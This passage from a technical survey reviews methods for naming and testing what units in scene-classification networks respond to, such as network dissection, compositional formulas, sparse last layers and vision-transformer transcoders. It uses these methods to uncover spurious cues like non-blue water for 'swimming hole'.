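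A scene version would also need a new rule for the correct answer. A cat with elephant skin is still a cat, but a beach whose sand has the surface of snow might be better described as a snowfield. Material is often part of what defines a natural scene, so a network that relied on the surface would not necessarily be taking a shortcut. The test would be fairer for places that people define by use, since a bedroom with brick walls is still a bedroom. Researchers could first ask people to label the edited photographs, keep those on which people agree, and count the network's answers as errors only when they differ from the agreed label.

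## Naming what single units in a scene network respond to

Editing photographs can only test cues that researchers already suspect. To find others, researchers have tried to name what each unit in a scene network responds to. A unit that responds to green water and has a large class weight for "swimming hole" would indicate a possible shortcut before anyone recolours a photograph.

### Objects that the labels never mentioned

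Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, compared two AlexNets, one trained on 205 scene categories from Places and the other on 1,000 object categories from ImageNet. They ran about 200,000 images through both, roughly half of scenes and half of objects, and found the 100 images that produced the highest average activity in each layer. In an early layer, these images were similar for the two networks, with object images making up 55% of the top 100 for the object network and 47% for the scene network. In the layer just before the category scores, the shares were 78% and 24%. The networks thus seem to respond to much the same simple patterns in early layers and to specialise in later ones.

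To name each unit, workers on Mechanical Turk then looked at the regions that activated it most in 60 images, wrote down what these regions had in common, and marked any that did not fit. In the last convolutional layer of the scene network, 15 units detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps, although Places has no label for lamps. Another 115 of the layer's 256 units did not detect any object. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these units may not have finished learning, or may respond to textures or parts of objects.

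They also asked why the network had learned these objects and not others, using photographs from SUN in which people had outlined every object. The number of units that detected an object correlated at 0.54 with how common the object was, and at 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which it was the most informative object. Training therefore tends to produce detectors for whatever separates the categories, which would include an object that has nothing to do with what defines the scene.

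Some of the detectors respond to proper cues. Zhou and colleagues removed outlined objects from photographs one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal least lowered the score for the correct label, until the network gave a wrong label. The bed was among the last objects left in 87% of bedroom photographs, and a wall in 28%. A bookcase was among the last left in 96% of bookstore photographs.

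### How network dissection labels a unit

Asking people about every unit is slow, and newer networks have thousands. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the job with a probe dataset, a set of annotated images used to find out what a unit responds to. Their dataset, Broden, combines several collections and covers 1,197 concepts, including 584 objects, 47 textures and 11 colours. People had outlined the objects, and a program labelled each pixel with one of the 11 colours.

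The method runs all the images through the network and finds, for each unit, the level that its activity exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. It enlarges the unit's map to the size of the photograph and counts everything above that level as active. It then compares the active region with each concept by intersection over union (IoU), a measure that researchers also use to score programs that outline objects:

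IoU = pixels that are active and show the concept / pixels that are active or show the concept

Suppose a unit is active on 200 pixels, water covers 300 pixels, and 100 pixels are in both regions. The two regions together cover 200 + 300 − 100 = 400 pixels, so the intersection over union (IoU) is 100/400 = 0.25. The unit gets the label of the concept with the highest IoU, and counts as a detector for that concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

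This cut-off is low. In the example, 20 shared pixels would be enough, so 90% of the active region could lie outside the water. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the method on these grounds, and notes that even the best published examples have an IoU of about 0.3 and that only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. Still, 20 shared pixels are far more than chance would produce. If 200 pixels are 0.5% of the dataset, the water covers 0.75%, and an unrelated unit would share only 1.5 pixels with it on average. A unit with a modest IoU can also help sort whole images. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found an aeroplane unit with an IoU of 0.09 in a scene network. Its peak activity alone separated aeroplanes from other ImageNet objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared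 with 50% for guessing.

Because the method uses a fixed top 0.5% of each unit's activity, it may overlook units for the most common colours. If a colour covers 12.5% of all pixels, even a unit that responds only to that colour has an IoU of at most 0.5/12.5, or 0.04, and just misses the cut-off. The 11 colour names share all the pixels, so each covers about 9% on average, and the most common could reach 12.5%. The 2020 study used the top 1% of activity, which doubles the maximum IoU for such a unit.

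### Colour, texture and object units in Places networks

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Zhou, Bau and colleagues had people describe the units of an AlexNet trained on Places205 and check each other's descriptions. The table sorts the units in the network's five convolutional layers by what the descriptions named.

| Described as | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
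|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part of an object | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Whole scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| No valid description | 39 | 130 | 137 | 126 | 62 |

People could describe 57 units in the first layer, and 55 of them responded to colour or texture. In the last layer they could describe 194, of which 35 responded to colour or texture. In 2020, Bau and colleagues matched the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG16 trained on Places365 to 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

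A unit named after an object may respond to the object's colour or texture, so these counts do not show that colour and texture matter little by the end. When Zhou and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet and trained it further on Places, a unit that had responded to white dogs became a waterfall detector, and it may still respond to anything white and shaggy. The labels of 117 of the layer's 256 units changed. The old and new concepts had a similar shape in 47 cases, a similar texture in 31 and similar colours in 18, while only 13 involved a similar type of object.

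The automatic labels are also least reliable for texture units, which makes them less useful for finding texture cues. In the last layer, raters accepted the label from network dissection for 75% of the object units and 67% of the colour units, but only 39% of the texture units.

Two further results suggest that the labels reflect real properties of the units. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of a Places AlexNet with 256 random mixtures of them that preserved all the information. The mixtures matched 80% fewer concepts than the original units. They also dissected a network that had learned to add colour to grey photographs. It had almost no colour detectors, as expected for a network whose input contains no colour.

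### Whether the network uses a unit

A unit can match a concept without affecting the network's answer, a gap that *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* also criticises. Removing the unit, by setting its activity to zero everywhere, tests its effect directly. Bau and colleagues tested how well the VGG16 could tell ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing gives 50%. Removing the four most important units, which responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 categories barely changed.

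Removing a single unit can greatly reduce a network's accuracy on some categories. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that removing a unit sensitive to waterfalls made a network worse at recognising waterfalls, fountains and hot springs. For more than half of the units in one layer, removing that unit alone lowered the accuracy of some category by over 10 percentage points, and the largest drop was 50 points.

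Removing a unit can show that the network relies on it to recognise a category, but not that the unit's label names the right property. The snow unit may respond to any bright, smooth ground, in which case removing it would reduce accuracy on ski resorts just as much. Telling whether a unit responds to snow or to brightness requires either a more exact label or an edited photograph, and the next study used both.

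### Formulas instead of single words

Many units respond to several things, or to one thing only under certain conditions, so no single word describes them well. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, labelled units with logical formulas that join concepts by AND, OR and NOT. In the earlier example, suppose that 120 of the 300 water pixels are blue and that the unit is active on only 10 of those. "Water AND NOT blue" then covers 180 pixels and shares 90 with the active region. Its IoU is 90/(200 + 180 − 90), or about 0.31, compared with 0.25 for "water".

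There are far too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas used a beam search. It scores each concept on its own and keeps the ten best. It then combines each of these with every other concept, scores the results, keeps the ten best, and repeats until the formulas contain ten concepts. Mu and Andreas applied this to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. Their probe photographs came from ADE20k, the part of Broden made up of scenes with outlined objects, and were labelled with 1,105 concepts.

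The average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten. Some gain was certain, because the search can keep a shorter formula if no longer one does better. The individual labels are better evidence that longer formulas help. Network dissection labels unit 106 a bullring detector, with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula, with an IoU of 0.17, includes pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts but excludes football fields. The unit evidently responds to sports grounds in general. Single-concept labels were also worse at distinguishing units. Fifteen units had the label "pool table", whereas 97% of the three-concept formulas were unique to one unit.

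Mu and Andreas inspected a random sample of 128 units and judged that 88 of them, or 69%, had learned a meaningful combination. The other 31% were mixed, meaning that they responded to at least some unrelated things, such as bookcases and fire stations. They sorted the 88 as follows:

| What the formula describes | Units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Things with related names that look alike | 50 | Towers, or bathrooms |
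| Things with unrelated names that look alike | 28 | Cradles, buses and fire escapes, which all have vertical rails |
| A narrower version of one concept | 10 | (water OR river) AND NOT blue |

The unit for vertical rails shows how a shortcut could arise. Rails are a reasonable cue for "fire escape", but cradles have them too. When Mu and Andreas pasted a cradle into a street photograph, the network could label the picture "fire escape", depending on the cradle's size and position.

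When limited to three concepts, the search assigned the formula for non-blue water to two of the 512 units, including unit 483. In *Knowledge-Aware Neuron Interpretation for Scene Classification*, Guan, Lécué and colleagues (2024) give what appears to be the same unit the single label "water", with an IoU of 0.14. That label is not wrong, but it gives no reason to test blue water.

A unit with a clear label can still respond to a spurious cue. The ResNet-18 was somewhat more accurate on inputs that activated its well-described units (correlation 0.31), but the correlation was −0.60 in another network Mu and Andreas studied, which judges whether one sentence follows from another. That network's most clearly labelled units tended to respond to superficial cues, such as the word "nobody", which often accompanies contradictions in the training data.

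### The blue-water and igloo tests

In this ResNet-18, the 512 units feed directly into the category scores. Mu and Andreas looked for units with a large class weight for a category and a label that seemed out of place for it. They then edited photographs to switch these units on or off. They also tested the edited photographs on an AlexNet, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-161, all trained on Places365.

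A unit for non-blue water was one of the main contributors to the "swimming hole" score. If the formula is right, turning the water blue should reduce the unit's activity and therefore that score. When Mu and Andreas made the water blue, many of the networks changed their label to "grotto". They suggest that the networks had learned a bias in the training data, which would be the same kind of bias as in the invented collection of swimming holes and grottos.

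A second unit contributed to the label "clean room", a dust-free room used in laboratories and factories, but also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a photograph of a corridor quite reliably changed the ResNet-18's label from "corridor" to "clean room", unless the igloo was too small. The other networks did not make this error, so Mu and Andreas attribute it to a peculiarity of the ResNet-18.

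The networks differ in design and in the random values from which training began, but they learned from the same photographs. An association they share is therefore more likely to come from the photographs than from an accident in one network's training. Of the 364 possible wrong labels, several networks switched to the same one. This is stronger evidence than a shared change of label alone, because the recolourings that Shamsabadi and colleagues tailored to one scene network often changed the labels of others too.

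This does not prove that the data is the cause. Besides a dataset, the networks share a convolutional design and a similar training method, and they received the same edited photograph. If blue water makes a pool among rocks look like a sea cave, people might call it a grotto too, and the new label would hardly be a mistake. Mu and Andreas report no human labels for the edited picture and no control change, such as recolouring the rocks. They illustrate the effect with one photograph and give no success rate.

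The non-blue-water unit explains only part of the change from "swimming hole" to "grotto". Lower activity in this unit reduces the swimming-hole score, which helps every other category equally, so it doesn't explain why the network chose "grotto". Perhaps "grotto" was already in second place, or perhaps other units respond to blue water and have positive weights for "grotto". A researcher could test whether other units are enough to cause the error by making the water blue, holding the non-blue-water unit at its original activity, and checking whether the label still changes.

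The training data may also have contributed to the igloo error. Clean rooms are usually white, so the photographs may encourage every network to associate white surfaces with clean rooms. The other three networks may have learned this association too weakly for one igloo to trigger it. Training several copies of the ResNet-18 from different random starting values would show how often the same photographs lead to the error. The most direct check for the blue-water test would be to train a network on swimming holes and grottos with the same mix of water colours.

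Mu and Andreas warn against treating a formula as causal proof that a network encodes a concept. They add that a network may still have a bias when no formula shows it, because the search can only use concepts that somebody has annotated.

### Different probe photographs, different labels

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how much the labels depend on the probe dataset. They applied network dissection to a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal, a collection of everyday photographs that is also part of Broden. Of the 123 units they labelled, 60 received very different labels from the two datasets. The table gives some examples, with the IoU in brackets.

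| Unit | Label from ADE20k | Label from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Plant (0.082) | Potted plant (0.194) |
| 318 | Computer (0.079) | TV (0.251) |
| 239 | Pool table (0.069) | Horse (0.171) |
| 257 | Tent (0.042) | Bus (0.279) |
| 446 | Pool table (0.193) | TV (0.086) |

The first two units have similar labels in both columns, but another unit's labels, pool table and horse, have no obvious connection. Ramaswamy and colleagues considered whether such units respond to both things. However, the label from one dataset usually scored below the 0.04 cut-off on the other.

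They suspect that the cause is a difference in what the two collections contain. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of the Pascal photographs and 0.5% of those in ADE20k. The method's threshold probably makes this worse. It is always set at the top 0.5% of a unit's activity on the probe photographs, so some regions count as active however weak the activity is. If a collection has no pool tables, a pool-table unit is named after whatever else activates it most.

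In a more extreme case, *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) used ADE20k to probe a network trained only to tell bird species apart. The labels given to its units included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.33, and "car", with an IoU of 0.22. Both values are far above the usual cut-off, although neither concept is useful for that task.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe photographs that resemble the training data. For a Places network, this favours ADE20k, the collection Mu and Andreas used, over Pascal. But similar photographs are likely to contain the same associations as the training data, which can hide the property a unit responds to. If the blue water in ADE20k is mostly open sea and the other water is mostly shaded pools, a unit that responds to shade will seem to respond to non-blue water. Adding more photographs of the same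 kind would not show which property the unit responds to, but recolouring the water without changing the light might.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also question whether scene networks build their answers from such concepts. They trained classifiers for the concepts in Broden and found that many were harder to learn than the scenes they are supposed to explain. One explanation of "bathroom" relied on toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs and screen doors, all of which were harder to recognise than a bathroom. A network might therefore recognise the bathroom before these objects, or by other means. The comparison favours the scenes, though, because the scene network had trained on all of Places365, whereas the concept classifiers were simple linear models that used features from an ImageNet network.

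### Labels from an open list of concepts

La Rosa and Gilpin wanted to avoid relying on human annotation. In their method, the user lists any concepts, and a segmentation program that accepts free text outlines each one in the probe photographs. The search for formulas then proceeds as before. Researchers can therefore probe a network with unannotated photographs like those it was trained on.

On a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, the automatic outlines gave an average IoU of 0.079 for the strongest activity, compared with 0.070 for human outlines. The two scores were measured against different outlines, so the higher one does not prove that the labels are more accurate. In a separate test, 100 participants rated how many of the concepts in each formula appeared in the active regions, from 1 for none to 5 for all. Both methods averaged 3.53.

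However, the two methods shared only 56% of their concepts at the strongest activity. Some differences were trivial, such as "CD player" and "video player" for the same machine. Others were errors by the segmentation program, which often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines.

The user can also correct the concept list after seeing the results. Unit 1's first formula combined "trade name", "brand name" and similar terms, and had an IoU of 0.093. The regions looked like shopfronts, so La Rosa and Gilpin added concepts for shops and shop windows, and the new formula included them and scored higher. Mu and Andreas already had "shop window" in their concept list and had given that label to unit 1 of their own ResNet-18. If the two are the same unit, La Rosa and Gilpin would have found the shop concepts at once with a better list.

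An open list still has to contain the right words, and the segmentation program has to recognise what they describe. La Rosa and Gilpin say the program segments visual patterns poorly, because such programs mostly learn to outline objects. The new method therefore does little to improve on the bad labels that network dissection already gave to texture units.

### What the weaker activity adds

The top 0.5% is an arbitrary choice. Bau and colleagues reported that their comparisons between networks held up under different cut-offs for the IoU, but that isn't evidence about the threshold for activity. The rest of a unit's activity can also affect the network's output, because a ResNet averages the whole map before applying the class weights. If a unit's activity is 10 at 0.5% of positions, 1 at another 30%, and 0 elsewhere, the average is 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35, and the strongest activity contributes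 only a seventh of it.

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided each unit's activity into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and searched for a separate formula for each. The labels changed with the range. One unit in a Places365 ResNet-18 responded to streets in every range, but in increasingly specific settings as its activity rose. Another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different levels. Mu and Andreas had found 31% of units to be mixed, looking only at the strongest activity. La Rosa and colleagues put the figure at about 85% over all five ranges, but warned that such judgements are subjective.

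In their results for the weakest activity, the formulas were mostly lists of colours and other very common things, such as "black OR blue OR grey". Untrained networks received the same kind of formula in every activity range. These are default labels, which the search returns when a unit's activity has no clear relation to any concept, so a colour in one does not show that the unit responds to colour. Default labels appeared in 93% of sampled units in the weakest range, 37% in the next and hardly any in the upper three.

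The default labels also had the highest scores. The average IoU was 0.27 in the weakest range and 0.09 in the strongest. Large regions can score high just because they overlap by chance. Two unrelated regions that each cover half of a picture share a quarter of it on average, which gives an IoU of 0.33. A colour label with a high IoU can therefore be meaningless, so researchers should first check whether an untrained network gets the same label. The label "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" is safer because it describes the strongest activity and names a particular thing.

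### Whether the search finds the best formula

With 1,105 concepts, there are about 12 billion ways to build a formula from three of them. A beam search scores only a tiny fraction of these, and can miss a good formula if its first part scores badly on its own. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) introduced a search that always finds the formula with the highest IoU. It calculates upper and lower limits on the IoU of families of formulas, and discards a family when its upper limit is below a score that another formula is certain to reach. On the full set of Broden concepts, this search took about 96 minutes per unit, slightly less than the original beam search, but improved beam searches take only about two minutes.

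For formulas of up to three concepts, beam search missed the best formula for 9% of units in a ResNet-18, 23% in an AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet-161. The best formulas scored only slightly higher than the ones beam search found. Among the ResNet-18 units where the two differed, the average IoU rose from 0.073 to 0.077. The choice of search therefore seems to matter much less than the choice of probe photographs, which changed about half of the labels in the test by Ramaswamy and colleagues.

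Even so, a small difference in the formula can change its meaning. For one unit, the beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. This is unsupported, because no photograph in the probe dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU but applies the exception only to flowers, where the photographs can confirm it. Likewise, the formula for the non-blue water unit excludes blue rivers as well as other blue water, but excluding blue rivers is supported only if the probe photographs include some on which the unit stays inactive.

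## Tracing a scene label to a few internal features

A unit that responds to blue water adds its class weight times its average activity to a category's score. A unit with a class weight of 0.5 and an average activity of 0.1 adds 0.05, while one with a weight of only 0.1 and an average activity of 2 adds 0.2.

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, ranked units by this product, averaging each unit's activity over the training photographs that a ResNet-50 assigned to a class and multiplying the result by the class weight. They showed Mechanical Turk workers the top five units for each of 232 ImageNet classes. The workers judged that 160 of the 1,160 units were spurious, meaning that they responded to something outside the object, and 93 classes had at least one such unit. The cues also affected other networks. A standard ResNet-50's accuracy on "drake" fell by more than 40% when Singla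 and Feizi added noise to the regions that activated any of the class's spurious units, but by less than 5% when they added it to the regions for any of the units that responded to the object itself.

Five units are a small fraction of the 2,048 in the network's final set. Whether they are enough to explain the decision depends on how much the other units contribute to it.

### Refitting the last layer

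Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, made the list shorter by changing the network. They kept everything a trained ResNet-50 had learned up to the last layer, including its 2,048 features (the average activities of its final units). They then fitted a new last layer that uses only a few features per class. The new class weights w minimise

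cost = average loss + λ × [ α × Σ|w| + (1 − α)/2 × Σw² ]

The first term measures how badly the layer fits the labels. The elastic-net penalty, in square brackets, grows with the size of the weights. Reducing any weight by 0.01 lowers Σ|w| by 0.01, however small the weight already is, so a feature that does too little to reduce the loss ends up with a weight of exactly zero. Reducing a weight from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers Σw² by only 0.0003, so the squared term rarely removes a feature. It spreads weight over features that rise and fall together. For two identical features, weights of 1 and 1 give the same Σ|w| as weights of 2 and 0, but a Σw² of 2 instead of 4. α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two penalties, and λ sets their overall strength. Wong and colleagues first rescaled all features to the same mean and spread, so that a weight's size would not depend on the feature's typical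 activity.

They solved this for 100 values of λ, starting with one large enough to make every weight zero. They then chose the layer with the fewest nonzero weights among those whose accuracy on held-back training photographs was no more than 5% below the best.

### What the largest features leave out

Wong and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet and on Places-10, a set of ten Places365 categories: airport terminal, boat deck, bridge, butcher's shop, outdoor church, hotel room, laundromat, river, ski slope and volcano. They also measured the accuracy of each last layer with only the ten features with the largest weights for each class, and with only the remaining features. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

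| Last layer | All features | Ten largest per class | Remaining features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places-10, original | 83.3 | 83.6 | 81.2 |
| Places-10, sparse | 77.4 | 77.4 | 10.0 |
| ImageNet, original | 74.0 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
| ImageNet, sparse | 72.2 | 69.8 | 10.8 |

In the sparse scene layer, all of the accuracy comes from the ten largest features. The others give 10%, the same as guessing among ten categories, probably because few classes had more than ten non-zero weights, so almost nothing remained. But in a second Places-10 network, trained on photographs with small misleading changes to the pixels, the remaining features of the sparse layer still gave 40.2%.

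The original scene layer is harder to interpret. Its ten largest features are enough to match its full accuracy, but it would lose only 2.1 points without them. The other 2,038 features can sort the photographs almost as well on their own and may use different cues, so finding no spurious cue in the top ten does not show that the network uses none. On ImageNet, the ten largest features are not enough to match the full accuracy.

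The removal experiments by Bau and colleagues seem to contradict this. When they repeated their ski-resort test for all 365 categories, removing the 20 most important units for a category lowered accuracy on it to an average of 53.0%, barely better than guessing. Removing the other 492 units instead lowered it by only 3.6 points on average. But these tests weakened one category and left most of the evidence for many competing categories intact. Wong and colleagues removed the largest features of all ten categories together, so the correct category could still score highest. Places as different as a river and a laundromat are also easy to tell apart by many features, unlike swimming holes and grottos.

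Accuracy fell from 83.3% to 77.4% partly because of the 5% rule, since a layer with more weights would have lost less. The loss can be larger with more categories. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues fitted last layers for all 365 Places categories. An ordinary layer scored 48.6%, and a sparse one with 25 to 35 weights per category scored 38.5%. Their features came from a network trained on ImageNet, so a network trained on scenes might lose less. *Take 5* (2023) reports losses of 0.1 to 0.4 points with at most five features per class, but its method can also retrain the features, so the result is weaker evidence about the original network.

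Oikarinen and colleagues reached 43.7% by putting a layer of 2,202 named concepts between the features and the sparse last layer. They used the language model GPT-3 to propose the concepts, and trained each output of the layer to rise and fall with CLIP's score for the concept's name. Such a model turns a scene label into a short sum. Ramaswamy and colleagues give an example built from annotated objects, in which the score for "golf course" starts at 3.71. Grass raises it by 2.61, sky by 1.85 and a person by 1.03, while a building lowers it by 1.94, a wall by 1.75 and a road by 0.87. A photograph with grass and sky but none of the other things scores 2.61 + 1.85 + 3.71 = 8.17. The weight for "person" is suspicious, because a golf course doesn't need people on it to be one. Concept names can also mislead, as unit names can. Oikarinen and colleagues also asked GPT-3 what people commonly see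 around each class, so their list of concepts would include some spurious cues by design.

### People looking for unintended patterns

Wong and colleagues ran several studies, all using ImageNet, to test whether people could use the shorter lists. The Places-10 networks appear only in the accuracy comparisons and in pictures of individual features, some arranged in the order the features enter the layer as λ falls. The studies are therefore evidence about the method but not about scene networks.

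In one study, workers saw images generated to show what five features respond to, along with the features' weights for an unnamed class. They chose which of three photographs the network would match most strongly to that class. They were right 63.0% of the time for the sparse layer and 35.6% for the original, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

In a second study, Wong and colleagues looked for unintended patterns. For each type of last layer, they picked 1,000 pairs of classes that shared a feature with a substantial weight for both. For each pair, workers saw the three photographs from each class that activated the feature most. They decided whether all six shared a pattern and, if so, described it in their own words and marked it as part of the object or the surroundings for each class. The workers found a pattern in 20% more cases for the sparse layer, and marked a smaller share of those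 patterns as surroundings.

The workers named colour and shape most often, but the study counts an object's colour as part of the object, so this does not show that most spurious cues are colours. The choice of pairs may also have favoured simple properties. For example, "marimba" and "ice lolly", a pair used in the instructions, have few parts in common but can both be brightly coloured. Singla and Feizi object that the workers saw whole photographs with no region highlighted, so when six photographs had several things in common, a worker could name one that did not activate the feature. A version of the study for scenes would also need a different question, because a beach does not have surroundings in the sense that a snorkel does.

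Some of the patterns did affect the labels. When Wong and colleagues edited a chain-link fence into photographs of other things, the network with the sparse layer labelled them "ballplayer", and when they added water it labelled them "snorkel".

They also traced errors to features. In a network whose last layer is a weighted sum, feature i favours the wrong class p over the correct class l by

(w(p,i) − w(l,i)) × a(i)

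In one ImageNet network with a sparse layer, setting the highest-valued feature to zero corrected 26% of the errors. Workers who did not know either label thought this feature's pattern was present in 71% of a sample of these photographs, compared with 17% for a randomly chosen feature.

This calculation could also help explain why the network chose "grotto" in Mu and Andreas's blue-water test. Each unit's contribution to the switch would be its change in activity after the recolouring, multiplied by the difference between its two class weights. In their ResNet-18, these contributions would add up exactly to the change in the gap between the two class scores.

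### A graph of concepts inside a vision transformer

The methods described so far examine only the last layer and rely on people to decide which features are suspicious. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, tried to automate the search and extend it to the whole network. They used vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers called a token. Usually, another token represents the whole image. Each layer first mixes information between tokens, a step called attention, and then transforms each token separately with a small network.

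A single number in a token often responds to several unrelated things. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second model that imitates the small networks using thousands of features, few of which are active at once. They call these features concepts. Each concept detects one pattern in a layer's input and adds a fixed list of numbers to the output of that layer and later ones. The strength of the link from concept s to a later concept t is

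link(s, t) = p(s and t both active) × (what s writes · what t reads)

The product in the second bracket is large when s adds the pattern that t detects, and it is fixed once the transcoder has been trained. It can also be large by chance for concepts that never appear together, so Chen and colleagues multiply it by the share of cases in which both are active.

To test these links on 50 ImageNet classes, the ten concepts most strongly linked to each class were set to their average activity. This lowered the accuracy of a transformer trained on ImageNet labels from 70% to 44%, while doing the same to ten random concepts lowered it to 66%. Choosing concepts by only one of the two factors lowered it to 60% or 62%, so the combined measure is better at finding concepts that matter to the label.

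The search for spurious cues starts with the concept that most influences a class score. It then measures how often each earlier concept is active alongside that one in photographs of the class from ImageNet, LVIS and Visual Genome. A concept with a strong link that is seldom active in these photographs is flagged as spurious. Among concepts that are often active, one with a strong link counts as a proper cue, and one with a weak link counts as something common that the network does not rely on. The search flagged graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", which both match earlier findings by other researchers.

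*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), which used a different method of splitting tokens into features, also found graffiti among the features behind the label "freight car", alongside containers and wheels. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the most important features in the early layers responded to green, and later ones responded to round shapes and round fruit. A feature in the ninth layer responded only to Granny Smiths. Green is a fair cue for this label because it helps define the variety.

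Chen and colleagues illustrate their search with only two classes and report no false-alarm rate, and people still have to look at a concept to name it. Mixing three collections also does not make the photographs unbiased. If barns appear under open sky in all three, the search will not flag sky as a spurious cue for "barn". It could also wrongly flag a cave roof, which helps to define a grotto, if most of the reference photographs show only the water.

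### What a scene version would need

No published study appears to have run this search on scene categories. The closest is *Discover-then-Name* (2024), which automatically finds and names concepts in CLIP and trains a classifier on them for Places365. Its explanation of "playroom" includes "rainbow", "birthdays" and "infant", and its explanation of "cliff" includes "rocks" but also "Gibraltar". "Rainbow" probably stands for bright colours, which a playroom could lack. But the method ranks concepts by their contribution to the label and does not check whether they also occur with the label elsewhere.

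A full scene version would need a transformer trained to name places and a transcoder trained on scene photographs. Features learned from object photographs may be partly usable. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that features learned only from ImageNet matched many of the labelled things in ADE20k's scenes. However, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence from language models that the features found depend on the data used to find them, and that a feature identified on one kind of text can fail on another.

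The hardest part would be finding suitable reference photographs. SUN is a poor choice because it uses the same category names as Places and also relies on web images. Greene's tripod photographs, or the Asian photographs in GeoPlaces, would be more likely to break the usual associations. Either set would need reliable labels and enough pictures of each category, including swimming holes with blue water.

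### The cost of explaining a substitute

Making a network's last layer sparse produces a different model. On Places-10, the two models' accuracies differ by 5.9 percentage points, so they must give different labels to at least 5.9% of the test photographs. From the accuracies alone, they could disagree on as many as 39.3%, if they never made an error on the same photograph.

A cue found in the sparse model may therefore be weaker in the original. Wong and colleagues measured this difference in a network that detects abusive comments. Adding the word "christianity" to an abusive comment made the sparse version label it harmless 74.4% of the time, and the original 62.2%. Adding the fences and water changed the original image network's label in only some cases. The sparse model can also miss a cue. If two features carry similar information, the penalty may remove the spurious one while the original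 layer still uses both.

Transcoders have a similar drawback. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) replaced the small networks inside a CLIP transformer with a transcoder's imitation of them. Doing this for every token in every layer reduced accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes from 80.4% to 68.9%, because errors built up from one layer to the next. Accuracy stayed at about 80% when they made the replacement only in the last few layers, or only for the token that represents the whole image. The early processing of patches, where colours and textures first appear, seems hardest to imitate. Chen and colleagues add that their transcoders capture attention only indirectly, and that the graph does not fully capture cause and effect.

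One way to avoid the problem is to deploy the sparse model itself, which is less accurate. Otherwise, a suspicious feature is a reason to test the original network on edited photographs.

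## Images generated from scene networks

A researcher needs some idea of what a suspicious feature responds to before testing it on edited photographs. Wong and colleagues gave their workers computer-generated images that strongly activated each feature. The same technique can generate an image for a whole category, such as "swimming hole". Green water in that image may mean the network treats green water as evidence for the label, but the technique can also colour the water.

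### Changing the pixels instead of the weights

Training keeps the photographs fixed and adjusts the network. Activation maximisation keeps the network fixed and adjusts an image step by step so that a chosen unit or category score rises. For category k, it looks for the image x with the highest value of

s(k, x) − λ × R(x)

where s(k, x) is the category's score for the image, R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The search usually starts from random noise. At each step a program calculates the gradient, which gives, for every colour value of every pixel, how fast this total would change if that value rose. It then changes all the values at once:

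new x = old x + η × gradient

Here η is the step size. Suppose raising one pixel's blue value by 1 would raise the total by 0.02, and raising its red value by 1 would lower the total by 0.01. If η is 100, the step adds 2 to the blue value and subtracts 1 from the red. Many such steps can turn noise into something recognisable.

The penalty is needed because most possible images look nothing like photographs, and some of them get very high scores. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier unconstrained searches that produced such unrecognisable images. One common penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages speckle. Other methods blur the image, shift it slightly at random, or start from an average of real photographs. These constraints also affect which cues a picture can show.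 Blurring removes fine texture even if the network relies on it, and an average photograph brings in colours that the network may not need.

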